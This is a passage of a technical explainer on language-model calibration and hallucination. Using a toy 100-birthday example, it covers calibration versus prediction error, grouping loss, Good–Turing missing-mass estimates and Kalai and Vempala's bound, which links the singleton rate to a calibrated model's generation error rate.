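| Memoriser | 0.4 | infinite | 2.73 | infinite | infinite | 0% |
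| Perfect model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The spreading model's three level sets are the 60 known birthdays, the 14,600 open statements and the 21,840 statements that the known birthdays rule out. In each set, the model's probability equals the average of p, so its calibration error is zero. It predicts the known birthdays as well as any model could. For each of the other 40 people, it gives the true date 1/365 of the date's probability in p, so its prediction error on statements about them is ln 365 = 5.90 nats. These statements make up 40% of fresh text, so the overall prediction error is 0.4 × 5.90 = 2.36 nats. The model also generates statements about these people 40% of the time, and on average 364 out of 365 of those are wrong, so 39.9% of everything it generates is wrong.

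Three of the four models have no calibration error, yet their generation error rates range from 0% to 99.7%. The memoriser, the only miscalibrated model, never generates a falsehood. Its prediction error is infinite because it gives probability zero to 40 true statements that will appear in fresh text. On the training data, its log loss is ln 60 = 4.09, which is better than the perfect model's 4.61.

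A less extreme case shows how differently the measures can change. Suppose the spreading model reserves only 0.3 of its probability for the 40 unknown people and divides the other 0.7 equally among the 60 known birthdays. The calibration error rises from 0 to 0.1 and the prediction error rises by just 0.02 nats, while the generation error rate falls from 39.9% to 29.9%.

When two models are perfectly calibrated, the one with lower prediction error can still have higher generation error. In the four-statement example, averaging p over the first two statements gives the model (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0), which has a prediction error of 0.253. Averaging over the last two gives (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which has a prediction error of 0.139. The last statement is the false one, so the model with lower prediction error generates a falsehood 10% of the time, while the other never does.

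### What forecasters learned about calibration

Meteorologists and statisticians separated calibration from other kinds of forecasting skill decades ago. They used proper scoring rules, which are penalties that a forecaster minimises on average by stating the true probability. Examples include log loss and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0.

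*A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) split the Brier score into what are now called uncertainty, resolution and reliability. Take the calibrated forecaster from earlier who says "10%" on half of the days and "50%" on the other half. It rains on 30% of days overall, so always saying "30%" would score 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is the uncertainty. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. The rain frequencies for the two forecasts, 10% and 50%, are each 0.2 away from 30%, so the resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, which is zero here. The score is 0.21 − 0.04 + 0 = 0.17.

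*On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) proves that the score from any proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events can be split into two parts. One part measures calibration, and the other measures refinement, which is how well the forecasts separate days when the event happens from days when it doesn't. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the three-part decomposition to events with any finite number of outcomes.

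*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits refinement into irreducible loss and grouping loss. In the weather case, the irreducible part comes from uncertainty in the weather itself. For the birthdays, it is the floor of 4.61 nats, which prediction error already leaves out.

A badly calibrated forecaster can still have a great deal of skill. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who always says "50%" is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another says "75%" before every wet day and "25%" before every dry one. This second forecaster is miscalibrated, but the forecasts show exactly which days will be wet and get a better Brier score of 0.0625.

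The second forecaster's mistake is also easy to correct, because anyone who notices that it always rains after a forecast of "75%" can read "75%" as "100%". In general, replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain that followed it removes the calibration part of the score and leaves the refinement part unchanged. Likewise, for language models, replacing g with p̄ removes the calibration loss but none of the grouping loss.

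This correction improves prediction, but it can make a model generate more falsehoods. The memoriser gives probability zero to all 36,440 unseen statements, so they form one level set. Recalibrating it means dividing 0.4 equally among them. Its prediction error falls from infinity to 2.73 nats, while its generation error rate rises from 0% to 40%. (The recalibrated memoriser is a slightly worse predictor than the spreading model because it wastes some probability on alternative birthdays for people whose birthdays it has memorised.)

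Grouping loss is harder to remove because it requires a way to tell the grouped cases apart. It's also harder to detect. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) points out that a calibration curve, which plots observed frequencies against a model's stated probabilities, cannot show it.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on grouping loss by dividing each level set into regions according to features of the cases. If a classifier gives 0.7 to every case in a level set, but the frequency is 0.6 in one region and 0.8 in another, there must be some grouping loss. They found grouping loss in modern image and language classifiers, particularly on data that differed from the training data.

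For arbitrary facts, this method would detect almost none of the grouping loss. If we divided the 14,600 open birthday statements by month, or by the first letter of the person's name, about one in 365 would be true in every region, apart from chance variation. The lower bound on the grouping loss would therefore be close to zero, even though the actual loss was 2.36 nats.

### Why calibration is attainable and low prediction error may not be

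Kalai and Vempala remark that, ignoring limits on computation, one can generally expect to get calibration error close to zero, but not KL divergence. They give the example that a model can easily be calibrated by generating a statement uniformly at random, as the blank model does. This requires a list of possible statements but no knowledge of which are true.

Foster and Hart describe a similar result for weather forecasts, a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster can guarantee good calibration in the long run whatever the weather does. The method requires no knowledge of meteorology, so Foster and Hart recommend judging experts by the Brier score instead of by calibration alone.

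Low prediction error requires information that the training data may not contain. For each of the 40 missing people, the model has to divide some probability among 365 dates, and nothing in the training data favours one date over another. An uneven division helps if the favoured date is right, but on average it does worse than an even one. For example, a model that puts half of a person's probability on one guessed date and spreads the rest evenly over the other 364 loses 0.69 nats if the guess is right and 6.59 if it's wrong. The average loss is 6.57 nats, compared with 5.90 for an even division.

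The spreading model is therefore the best possible predictor on average, given these training data and given that real text mentions all 100 people equally often. Its 2.36 nats of prediction error come from gaps in the training data, not from the model's design or training. To get the error below 0.1 nats, the data would have to cover at least 99 of the 100 people. If each training text mentions one person at random, about 90 texts leave 40% of the people unseen on average, but leaving only 1% unseen takes about 460.

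Some facts follow a rule that a model can learn. Suppose a model has not learned to add, and gives 100 possible answers to a new sum the same probability. If one of the 100 is always correct, the model is calibrated but wrong 99% of the time, much as it would be with birthdays. But here it can remove the grouping loss by learning addition, even if that sum never appears in the training data.

Foster and Hart give an equivalent example about weather. If each day is an independent coin toss between rain and no rain, no forecaster can expect a long-run Brier score below 0.25. But if rain tends to last exactly two days, a forecaster who spots the pattern can do better. When the pattern makes the next day's weather 90% certain, the score for such days falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

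So arbitrary facts aren't the only case where a model can have zero calibration error and large prediction error. But with arbitrary facts, a more capable model trained on the same data can't be expected to predict more accurately.

### The same result for questions

So far, the models have generated statements unprompted. Now suppose someone asks a model for a particular person's birthday, and it picks an answer at random according to its probabilities. If the probabilities of all the answers are calibrated, not just that of the most likely one, we can compute without knowing any of the correct answers how often the model will be right.

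Consider every case in which the model gives some possible answer a probability of q. Calibration here means that a share q of these answers are correct. The model also gives such an answer with probability q, so on average the answer contributes q × q to the chance of a correct reply. Adding up all the possible answers gives

chance of a correct reply = average over questions of Σ q²

For an unknown birthday, each of the 365 dates has q = 1/365, so the chance of a correct answer is 365 × (1/365)² = 1/365, or about 0.27%. For a known birthday, it is 1. If 60 of 100 people are known and the questions cover everyone equally, the model is right 0.6 + 0.4/365 = 60.1% of the time. It is wrong 39.9% of the time, the same as the spreading model's generation error rate.

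This result comes from Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. They note that an expected calibration error of zero isn't enough if it covers only the model's top answer. Suppose a model always gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The top answer is right half of the time, matching its probability, but whenever it is wrong, the correct answer is the one at 0.1. The sum of squares is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42, while the actual chance of a correct reply is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30.

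A model can always give its most probable answer instead of picking one at random. This can help when the probabilities are uneven. In the earlier example with a 70% and a 30% date, it raised the chance of being right from 58% to 70%. But it doesn't help with an unknown birthday, because all dates are equally probable and the chance of being right remains 1/365.

The sum of squares is also the probability that two independent replies to the same question agree, so a calibrated model's accuracy equals how often its replies agree. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in image classifiers. They trained the same network twice on the same data and could estimate its error rate on new, unlabelled images from how often the two versions disagreed. They attribute this to groups of such networks being well calibrated.

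Kirsch and Gal object that this way of measuring accuracy without checking any answers is circular, because one needs labels to find out whether the networks are calibrated on the new data. In their experiments, calibration was also worse where the networks disagreed more, which is where a reliable estimate would be most useful. Agreement can also be high when accuracy is zero, as when a model always gives the same wrong date for someone's birthday.

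### Calibration on training data and on fresh data

Another way to connect calibration with generalisation is to ask whether a model that is calibrated on its training data remains calibrated on fresh data. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) studied this in image classifiers, mostly by training networks to tell cars from trucks. They measured the expected calibration error described earlier.

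In experiments by Carrell and colleagues, networks were nearly always well calibrated on their training images, even early in training, when they still made many mistakes. The difference in calibration error between training and test images was no larger than the difference in error rate. The researchers say that neither pattern holds universally, but they conclude that networks with a small generalisation gap tend to be well calibrated on new images.

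A model can have low calibration error and still make many mistakes. One large network was trained with repeated passes over the same 10,000 images. Early in training, its calibration error was below 0.05 on both training and test images, although it misclassified more than 20% of the test images. Later it fitted the training images almost perfectly and became overconfident. Its test error rate fell, but its calibration error on test images rose until it was close to the error rate.

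These results are consistent with the birthday table. They connect calibration with the *gap* between training and test performance, and a model with no gap can still be wrong most of the time, as the blank model is.

*What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves a related result for classifiers. If a training method ensures that a model behaves similarly on training and fresh data under a broad class of statistical tests, the model's calibration error will be similar on both.

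A model that generates arbitrary facts can't always be calibrated on both its training data and fresh text. The memoriser is calibrated on its training data but has a calibration error of 0.4 on fresh text. The spreading model has a calibration error of zero on fresh text but 0.4 on the training data, because only 60% of its output concerns the known birthdays. The blank model is calibrated on both, but only because it gives seen and unseen statements the same probability. A model that always gives them different probabilities cannot match both the training data, where unseen statements never occur, and fresh text, where they make up 40%.

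## Why does training on text reduce calibration error, and how calibrated are real models?

Nothing in the definition of a language model keeps its calibration error small. Training might, because developers train a model to lower its log loss, and Kalai and colleagues show that a model with a large δ could lower its log loss by a very simple change. (As before, A is the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and δ = |g(A) − p(A)|.)

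### One number that lowers the loss

Multiply the probability of every statement in A by some number s and leave the other statements alone. The probabilities no longer add up to one, so divide them all by their new total:

Z(s) = s × g(A) + 1 − g(A)

Statements in A end up with s/Z(s) times their old probability, and all other statements with 1/Z(s) times theirs. A share p(A) of fresh text comes from A, so the log loss becomes

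L(s) = L(1) − p(A) × ln s + ln Z(s)

The slope of this curve is −p(A)/s + g(A)/Z(s). At s = 1 the model is unchanged and Z is 1, so the slope is g(A) − p(A), whose magnitude is δ. If the model generates statements from A too often, the slope is positive and a slightly smaller s lowers the loss, while a slightly larger s lowers it if the model generates them too rarely. Rescaling can therefore lower the loss unless δ = 0.

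One model of the hundred birthdays relies heavily on memory. It gives 90% of its probability to the 60 known birthdays and spreads the other 10% evenly over the 14,600 open statements about the other 40 people. Only the known birthdays are above the threshold, and they make up 60% of fresh text, so δ = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Setting s to 0.9 lowers the log loss by 0.031 nats, close to the slope of 0.3 times the step of 0.1, or 0.03. The log loss is lowest at s = 1/6, which turns this model into the spreading model. Its prediction error falls from 2.67 to 2.36 nats, and its generation error rate rises from 10% to 39.9%.

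Training never reaches an exact minimum, but δ must still be small near a minimum. By Pinsker's inequality, the best s lowers the loss by at least 2δ² nats. So if rescaling could lower a model's loss by no more than 0.0002 nats, its δ is at most 0.01.

Each level set B could also have its own factor. The best factors are p(B)/g(B), which turn g into p̄ and lower the loss by exactly the calibration loss. But a model with a million level sets would require a million factors, while the argument for a small δ uses only one. The argument therefore supports a small δ much better than it supports a small level-set error.

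### What the argument assumes

Kalai and colleagues restrict their conclusion to models powerful enough to approximate the rescaling. The trigram model of Ana and Ben isn't powerful enough, because it can't raise the probability of "March" for Ana without also raising it for Ben. As a result, its calibration error for statements is 0.42, even though it has the lowest log loss of any trigram model on that text.

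Training must also have come close to a local optimum, a point where no small change to the model lowers the loss on fresh text. Lowering the loss on the training texts alone can make calibration worse. In the birthday example, every training text states a known birthday, so for the model that gives these 90% of its probability, the slope on the training data is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Fitting those texts more closely would push the 90% towards 100%, but the correct figure for fresh text is 60%.

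Training on each text only once largely avoids this problem, because every text is new to the model. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training after that point, because the share of misclassified images may still be falling. This would explain why some image classifiers are badly overconfident while the base models they tested were not.

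The same process can't supply the missing birthdays, because the training data contain no information about them. The factor s is a single number, which the model can estimate from how often fresh text concerns someone not seen before. The birthdays of 40 people, each with 365 possible dates, amount to about 340 bits of missing information. Rescaling can't help, since it treats all 14,600 open statements alike, and singling out one date per person would be a guess that raises the loss on average.

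### When minimising a loss gives calibration

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, but minimising it doesn't always produce a calibrated model. The user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used software library, claimed that it does for logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no data. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. Half of the cases are negative, with a value x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true chance of a positive case is therefore 0 when x is below −1, ½ between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. A smooth S-curve can't follow these steps, so its forecasts vary with x between x = −1 and x = 1, even though the frequency of positives there is always ½. A constant forecast of ½ for every case would be perfectly calibrated, but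 its log loss is higher, so minimising log loss doesn't select it.

They prove that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its forecasts, such as reading every "70%" as "60%", lowers the loss. This holds even if the forecasts are far from the best possible.

They also prove a version for imperfect forecasters. It allows only gentle relabellings, in which similar forecasts get similar corrections, and it measures miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, which doesn't jump when forecasts change slightly. For squared loss,

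(smooth calibration error)² ≤ largest possible saving ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error)

If no gentle relabelling of a model's forecasts can reduce its loss by more than 0.0001, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Logistic regression fails this condition because it can only produce S-curves, and its relabelled forecasts are no longer S-curves. A deep network can carry out a relabelling with a few extra layers, so a well-trained one should have little left to gain from relabelling. That last step is a conjecture about how networks train, which Błasiok and colleagues call informal.

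Błasiok, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2023) prove a related theorem in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*. It concerns a stricter requirement, calibration within every sufficiently large group that a small network can pick out. A network with the lowest squared loss for its size approximately meets this requirement, except at a limited number of sizes. For small networks of 100 nodes and a tolerance of 0.1, there are at most 10,200 exceptions. If a small network could pick out a group with biased forecasts, attaching it to the large network would noticeably lower the loss. This can happen only a limited number of times because the loss is between 0 and 1.

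The theorem concerns minimising the loss over the whole data distribution, which includes the 40 birthdays missing from the training data. A large enough network that reached this minimum would learn those birthdays, so the theorem does not guarantee that a network trained without them is calibrated on them. Błasiok and colleagues state that the theorem does not address how much data is needed or whether the usual training algorithms find the minimum.

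### Exam letters

The best-known measurement comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which contains two calibration histograms for GPT-4, one from before reinforcement learning (further training that makes highly scored responses more likely) and one from after. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities matched how often its answers were correct. Afterwards, they matched less well. Kalai and colleagues reprint the histograms as evidence that base models are calibrated. Reinforcement learning doesn't minimise log loss on real text, so the rescaling argument gives no reason to expect δ to stay small.

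The histograms cover multiple-choice questions, where the only plausible responses are the letters A, B, C and D. They compare the probabilities a model gives its answers with how often those answers are correct, not the probabilities of statements with their frequency in text. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) has the same limitation. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were correct 93% of the time. For its predecessor, GPT-3.5, the figure was 55% at a similar probability. The researchers could run this test only on multiple-choice questions and described the calibration of longer answers as an open problem.

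### Calibration over meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues studied longer answers in 2025. They measured a model's confidence in an answer by the proportion of its replies to a question that share that answer's meaning. Their theory extends the relabelling result to language models. Suppose a model's most common answer has a probability of 0.7 on some set of questions but is correct on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer until the total is 0.6 would reduce the loss by about 0.02 nats per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

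A language model, however, must make this adjustment word by word. To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it must change the probability of the first word, which requires an estimate of how likely it is to end up answering "Paris" in any wording. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be well calibrated when it can estimate the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the right one. Parts of this explanation are unproven, including the assumption that training finds all the easy improvements.

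They tested the prediction in over 650 evaluations, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For each question, they showed the model five worked examples and sampled 50 replies.

Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration error was uncorrelated with accuracy, as expected from the theory of grouping loss.

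Base models were poorly calibrated in mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. On the easier problems, their most common answer was nearly always right but appeared in far fewer than 100% of the replies, so the models were underconfident. The proposed explanation is that a model usually can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of final answers directly from the question. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way were better calibrated.

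Models with further training were often overconfident. In one comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model, the base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version trained on preferences between pairs of answers. Unlike the training of the other two versions, preference training does not minimise log loss.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also attributes poor calibration to the further training, after separating its effect from that of the chat format that developers usually introduce at the same time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats this effect as a general pattern, but there are exceptions. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), a test of how well models sort requests by purpose, calibration worsened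 after such training in five of eight models and improved in three. For Qwen2.5-7B, the expected calibration error fell from 0.173 to 0.066. That study used an approximate measure of confidence on a classification task, so it doesn't contradict the results on open questions, but it is evidence against a universal rule.

### Drift in long texts

Long texts are where base models clearly fail. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, compared a model's log loss on real text with its entropy, which is the same average taken over the model's own text:

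entropy = Σ g(y) × (−ln g(y))

A model is entropy calibrated if its entropy equals its log loss. Any model with zero calibration error is entropy calibrated, because −ln g(y) is constant within a level set, so both averages depend only on the level sets' total probabilities, which are the same under g and p. For example, the spreading model's entropy and log loss are both 6.97 nats. A gap between entropy and log loss therefore proves that a model has some calibration error over whole texts. A model with no gap can still have calibration error, because errors in different level sets can cancel.

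Braverman and colleagues found large gaps between language models' perplexity on real text and on their own long generations. Perplexity expresses uncertainty as a number of equally likely next words. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text and 61.2 on its own generations. Its uncertainty was close to the right level at the start of a generated text and rose as the text went on.

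In later models, entropy still drifts away from log loss as they generate text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested base models with up to 72 billion parameters from four families. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy was well above log loss, and the gap widened along the text. For the two prose datasets the scaling exponent was about −0.05, so a model ten times larger has a gap only about 11% smaller. For code the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size roughly halves the gap.

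One hypothesis is that a model's text becomes incoherent after the model generates something rare. In a simplified version, a generator stores the tokens it saw in training, and its text becomes incoherent once it produces a token it saw only once. The chance of this falls as the training data grow, slowly for prose, where rare words make up much of the text, and faster for code. The measured exponents roughly agree with this prediction, though three datasets are too few to establish the link.

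A model can drift despite low log loss because small errors add up. An error of 0.01 nats per word comes to 10 nats over 1,000 words. Pinsker's inequality then gives an upper bound of √5, or about 2.24, on the calibration error, which is uninformative because calibration error can't exceed 1. For a ten-word statement, the same error per word would give a bound of 0.22. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates a bound of this kind for entropy.

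Training hasn't removed the drift because the correction takes too much computation. Braverman and colleagues have their own version of the rescaling argument, in which they raise the probability of every text to the power 1 + α and renormalise. At α = 0, the slope of the log loss is the log loss minus the model's entropy, so a model with too much entropy could lower its loss by increasing α. This adjustment also involves a single number, but renormalising requires a sum over every possible text of that length, which no computer can do. The rescaling argument covers only improvements that the model can actually make, so it doesn't rule out the drift.

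The usual remedy sharpens the probabilities for each next word separately. Cao and colleagues found that this reduces entropy but raises log loss. They found the same for training a model to follow instructions, which left the largest models with too little entropy. They also prove that one could remove the gap without raising log loss if one could accurately predict how uncertain the rest of the text will be after each candidate word. Their procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every candidate word at every position.

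### Birthdays in a large model

None of these measurements compares how often a large pretrained model generates an arbitrary fact with how often real text states it. The case for a small δ on such facts therefore depends on the rescaling argument and on results about related quantities. Drift is weak evidence against a small δ here, because it builds up over hundreds of words and a statement of someone's birthday is short.

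The factual questions in the study by Nakkiran and colleagues come closest to arbitrary facts, since many of their answers follow from no rule. But the researchers checked only each model's most common answer, and calibration on that answer doesn't determine how often a randomly chosen reply is correct. Fifty replies are also too few to measure confidence when a question has hundreds of equally likely answers. If a model picks uniformly among 365 dates, there is a 97% chance that some date appears at least twice in 50 replies. The model's measured confidence in that date is then at least 4%, while the date's chance of being right is 0.27%, so a perfectly calibrated model would look slightly overconfident.

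Researchers who measure calibration over statements have mostly used small artificial settings. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which studies training methods that protect personal data, reuses Miao and Kearns's set-up because the true distribution of facts is known there. It uses a bigram model, which predicts each item from the one before it. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained much larger open models and report that repeated training raised the models' calibration error. However, they used chemical formulas and DNA sequences, which are not fully arbitrary because existing knowledge makes some unseen answers more likely than others.

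## How do facts seen only once set a floor under the error of a calibrated model?

The spreading model gives 0.4 of its probability to the 40 people missing from its training data. This 0.4 is the missing mass. A developer who has only the training data cannot observe it, but can estimate it by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the data and dividing by the number of training texts. Kalai and Vempala proved that the result, the singleton rate, is also roughly a floor under the generation error rate of a calibrated model, as long as nothing distinguishes the unseen truths from false statements, and false statements greatly outnumber true ones.

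### Two kinds of sparsity

It is easy to confuse two meanings of "sparse" here. The singleton rate is high when the training data seldom repeat a fact. Truth sparsity is high when only a few of the plausible statements are true. Let F be the set of true statements and H the set of false ones. Kalai and Vempala call the facts s-sparse if

|F| ≤ e^(−s) × |H|

With 364 false birthdays for every true one, s is ln 364, or about 5.9. With a million falsehoods per truth, it is about 13.8.

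Truth sparsity and the singleton rate can vary independently. Someone could wrongly name thousands of cities as the capital of France, so truth sparsity is high, but real text names Paris so often that the fact is never a singleton. For the question of whether a stranger's house number is odd or even, the training data may mention each house only once, so the singleton rate is high, but each true statement has only one false alternative. A model that guesses about unseen houses is right half of the time, so its error rate can be well below the singleton rate. The theorem therefore needs truth sparsity as well as singletons.

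### Estimating the missing mass

Suppose the training data consist of 91 texts, each giving the birthday of a person picked at random from a group of 100. The texts mention 60 people, of whom 37 appear once and the other 23 account for the remaining 54 texts. The singleton rate is 37/91 = 0.41, close to the true missing mass of 0.40, and computing it doesn't require knowing that the group has 100 people.

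The denominator is the number of texts, not the number of different facts. Dividing 37 by the 60 people mentioned would give 0.62, which is not an estimate of the missing mass.

This method is called the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It works because we can remove one of the 91 texts at random and treat it as a new text. The removed text is about someone the other 90 don't mention exactly when it is one of the 37 singletons, which has probability 37/91. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) records Good and Turing's observation that this relation is exact on average, meaning that the expected missing mass after n texts equals the expected singleton rate after n + 1.

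The formulas make the same point. A fact with probability p is absent from all n texts with probability (1 − p)^n. It then contributes p to the missing mass, so

expected missing mass = Σ p(1 − p)^n

The fact appears exactly once if one of the n texts states it and the other n − 1 don't, which has probability n × p(1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all facts gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by n gives

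expected singleton rate = Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1)

The sums differ only in the exponent. For the hundred birthdays, p is 0.01 and n is 91, so the expected missing mass is 0.99^91 = 0.401 and the expected singleton rate is 0.99^90 = 0.405. On average, the singleton rate overestimates the missing mass by at most 1/n. The difference between the sums is Σ p²(1 − p)^(n−1), which is 1/n times the expected total probability of the singletons, and that total can't exceed 1.

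Any particular training set can still be unlucky. But replacing one text changes the number of singletons by at most two, so no single text has much influence on the rate. Using earlier results of this kind, Kalai and Vempala show that with probability at least 1 − η,

|missing mass − singleton rate| ≤ 3 × √(ln(4/η)/n)

where η is the chance of failure that one is willing to accept. (They write δ for it, which here already stands for the single-threshold calibration error.) The bound holds for every data distribution. At 99% confidence, η is 0.01, and the gap is at most 0.0073 with a million texts. With 91 texts the bound is 0.77, which is almost useless.

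The usual error is much smaller than these bounds. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n for the worst-case distribution, so the typical error is about 0.08 for 91 texts and 0.0008 for a million. No method can have a worst-case mean squared error below 0.25/n, so a better estimate could reduce the typical error by at most slightly more than a third.

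### What the theorem assumes

A model that happens to contain all 100 correct birthdays generates no falsehoods and is perfectly calibrated. No theorem can rule out such a model if the birthdays are fixed in advance, because a program could contain the right list. Kalai and Vempala therefore treat the world as random. A random draw first decides which statements are true and how often real text states each of them. A second draw then produces n independent training texts from the resulting data distribution. The learning algorithm receives the texts but not the result of the first draw, so it can get the missing birthdays right only by luck.

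Besides independent draws and a world that doesn't change, they make four assumptions:

1. Each text contains at most one statement.
2. Real text contains only true statements, and every true statement has some chance of appearing in it.
3. The facts are s-sparse.
4. The world is regular, which means that the training data give no reason to favour one unseen statement over another.

In its strict form, regularity requires that, given the training data, every unseen statement has the same probability of being true and the same expected frequency in real text. In Kalai and Vempala's example of a regular world, the true statements are a random selection from the full list, placed in random order, and their frequencies fall along a power law. The second might be half as common as the first, and the third a third as common as the first. Some facts are far more common than others, but nothing in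 the training data shows which of the unseen statements are the common ones, or even which are true.

Birthdays are not strictly regular, because a known birthday rules out that person's other dates, while each date for an unseen person still has a 1 in 365 chance. Kalai and Vempala also prove a relaxed version that allows for such exclusions.

### The bound

Under these assumptions, whatever the learning algorithm, the following holds with probability at least 1 − η over both draws:

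generation error rate ≥ singleton rate − calibration error − 3e^(−s)/η − √(6 ln(6/η)/n)

This bound is the first corollary in Kalai and Vempala's paper, and its last two terms allow for chance. The term 3e^(−s)/η accounts for lucky guesses and shrinks as truth sparsity rises. The square-root term accounts for the gap between the singleton rate and the missing mass, and shrinks as the training data grow. Das and Srivastava point out that the square-root term disappears if one states the bound using the missing mass instead of the singleton rate.

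The calibration error can be measured as Mis_b with any number of adaptive bins, or as the distance for logarithmic bins. The generative calibration error can also be used, but it lowers the floor by a further ε, the width of the bins.

The bound has no term for the model's architecture or size. These can affect the model's error rate only by changing its calibration error, which shifts the floor, or by raising the error rate above the floor.

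### Why the floor holds

The proof traces the missing mass from real text to the model's output and shows that nearly all of it must fall on false statements there. Let U be the set of unseen statements and O the set of seen ones. The missing mass is p(U), the total probability of U in real text.

First, a calibrated model must generate unseen statements. The calibration error is the largest gap between g and p̄ on any group of statements, where p̄ is p averaged within the model's level sets or bins. U is one such group, so

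g(U) ≥ p̄(U) − calibration error

p̄(U) might be smaller than p(U), because averaging can move probability from an unseen statement to a seen one. Suppose one group contains an unseen truth with probability 0.1 and nine seen facts with probability 0.01 each. The average is 0.019, so averaging moves 0.081 from the unseen truth to the seen facts. But a model could form such a group only by luck, since the training data doesn't show which unseen statement is the common one.

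Kalai and Vempala show that averaging probabilities within a group raises each seen statement's probability by at most the average probability of the group's unseen statements. Under regularity, each unseen statement has an expected probability of at most 1/|U|, where U is the set of unseen statements. There are |O| seen statements, so averaging moves an expected probability of at most |O|/|U| from unseen statements to seen ones. All seen statements are true and all false ones are unseen, so this bound is at most |F|/|H|, the ratio of true statements to false ones, which is at most e^(−s).

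The last step is to subtract the probability that the model puts on unseen statements that are true. The model can spread its probability over U in any way, but by regularity every statement in U has the same chance of being true. This chance is the expected number of unseen truths divided by |U|, which is again at most e^(−s), so the model's expected probability on unseen truths is also at most e^(−s). Uzunoglu and colleagues single out this step because it leaves a model almost no chance of discovering anything, so they drop regularity in their theory of scientific discovery.

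Everything else the model generates from U is false. On average, the sum of the generation error rate and the calibration error is therefore at least the missing mass minus 2e^(−s).

The shortfall can occasionally be large even when its average is small. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds 100 times its average at most 1% of the time. Kalai and Vempala use two-thirds of the permitted failure probability η for this step, which turns 2e^(−s) into 3e^(−s)/η. They use the remaining third for the Good–Turing estimate, which gives the square-root term.

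Regularity requires equal chances of being true, which limits lucky guesses, and equal expected frequencies, which limits how much probability averaging can move. Without the second requirement, Kalai and Vempala can prove only a weaker bound, in which the sparsity term is multiplied by the number of training texts. Das and Srivastava note that this bound becomes trivial once the number of texts exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements per true one, or about a million texts if there are a million falsehoods per truth. They later remove this dependence on the amount of data, but the resulting floor is much lower.

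### Numbers at 99% confidence

With η = 0.01, the sparsity term is 300 × |F|/|H| and the sampling term is about 6.2/√n, or about 0.006 for a million training texts.

The sparsity term varies much more. For birthdays it is 300/364 = 0.82, so even if every training text stated a different person's birthday, making the singleton rate 1, the bound would only guarantee an error rate of at least about 17%. With a singleton rate of 0.41, the right-hand side is negative, so the bound does not rule out an error rate of zero.

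Now suppose each statement gives a person's lunch on a particular day, with 1,000 possible dishes and 1,000 possible restaurants. Each true statement then has about a million false alternatives, and the sparsity term is 0.0003. If the singleton rate is 0.5, a perfectly calibrated model must have a generation error rate of at least 0.5 − 0.0003 − 0.0062 = 0.493.

| Falsehoods per truth | Average shortfall, at most | Sparsity term at 90% confidence | Sparsity term at 99% confidence |
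|---|---|---|---|
| 364 | 0.0055 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 |

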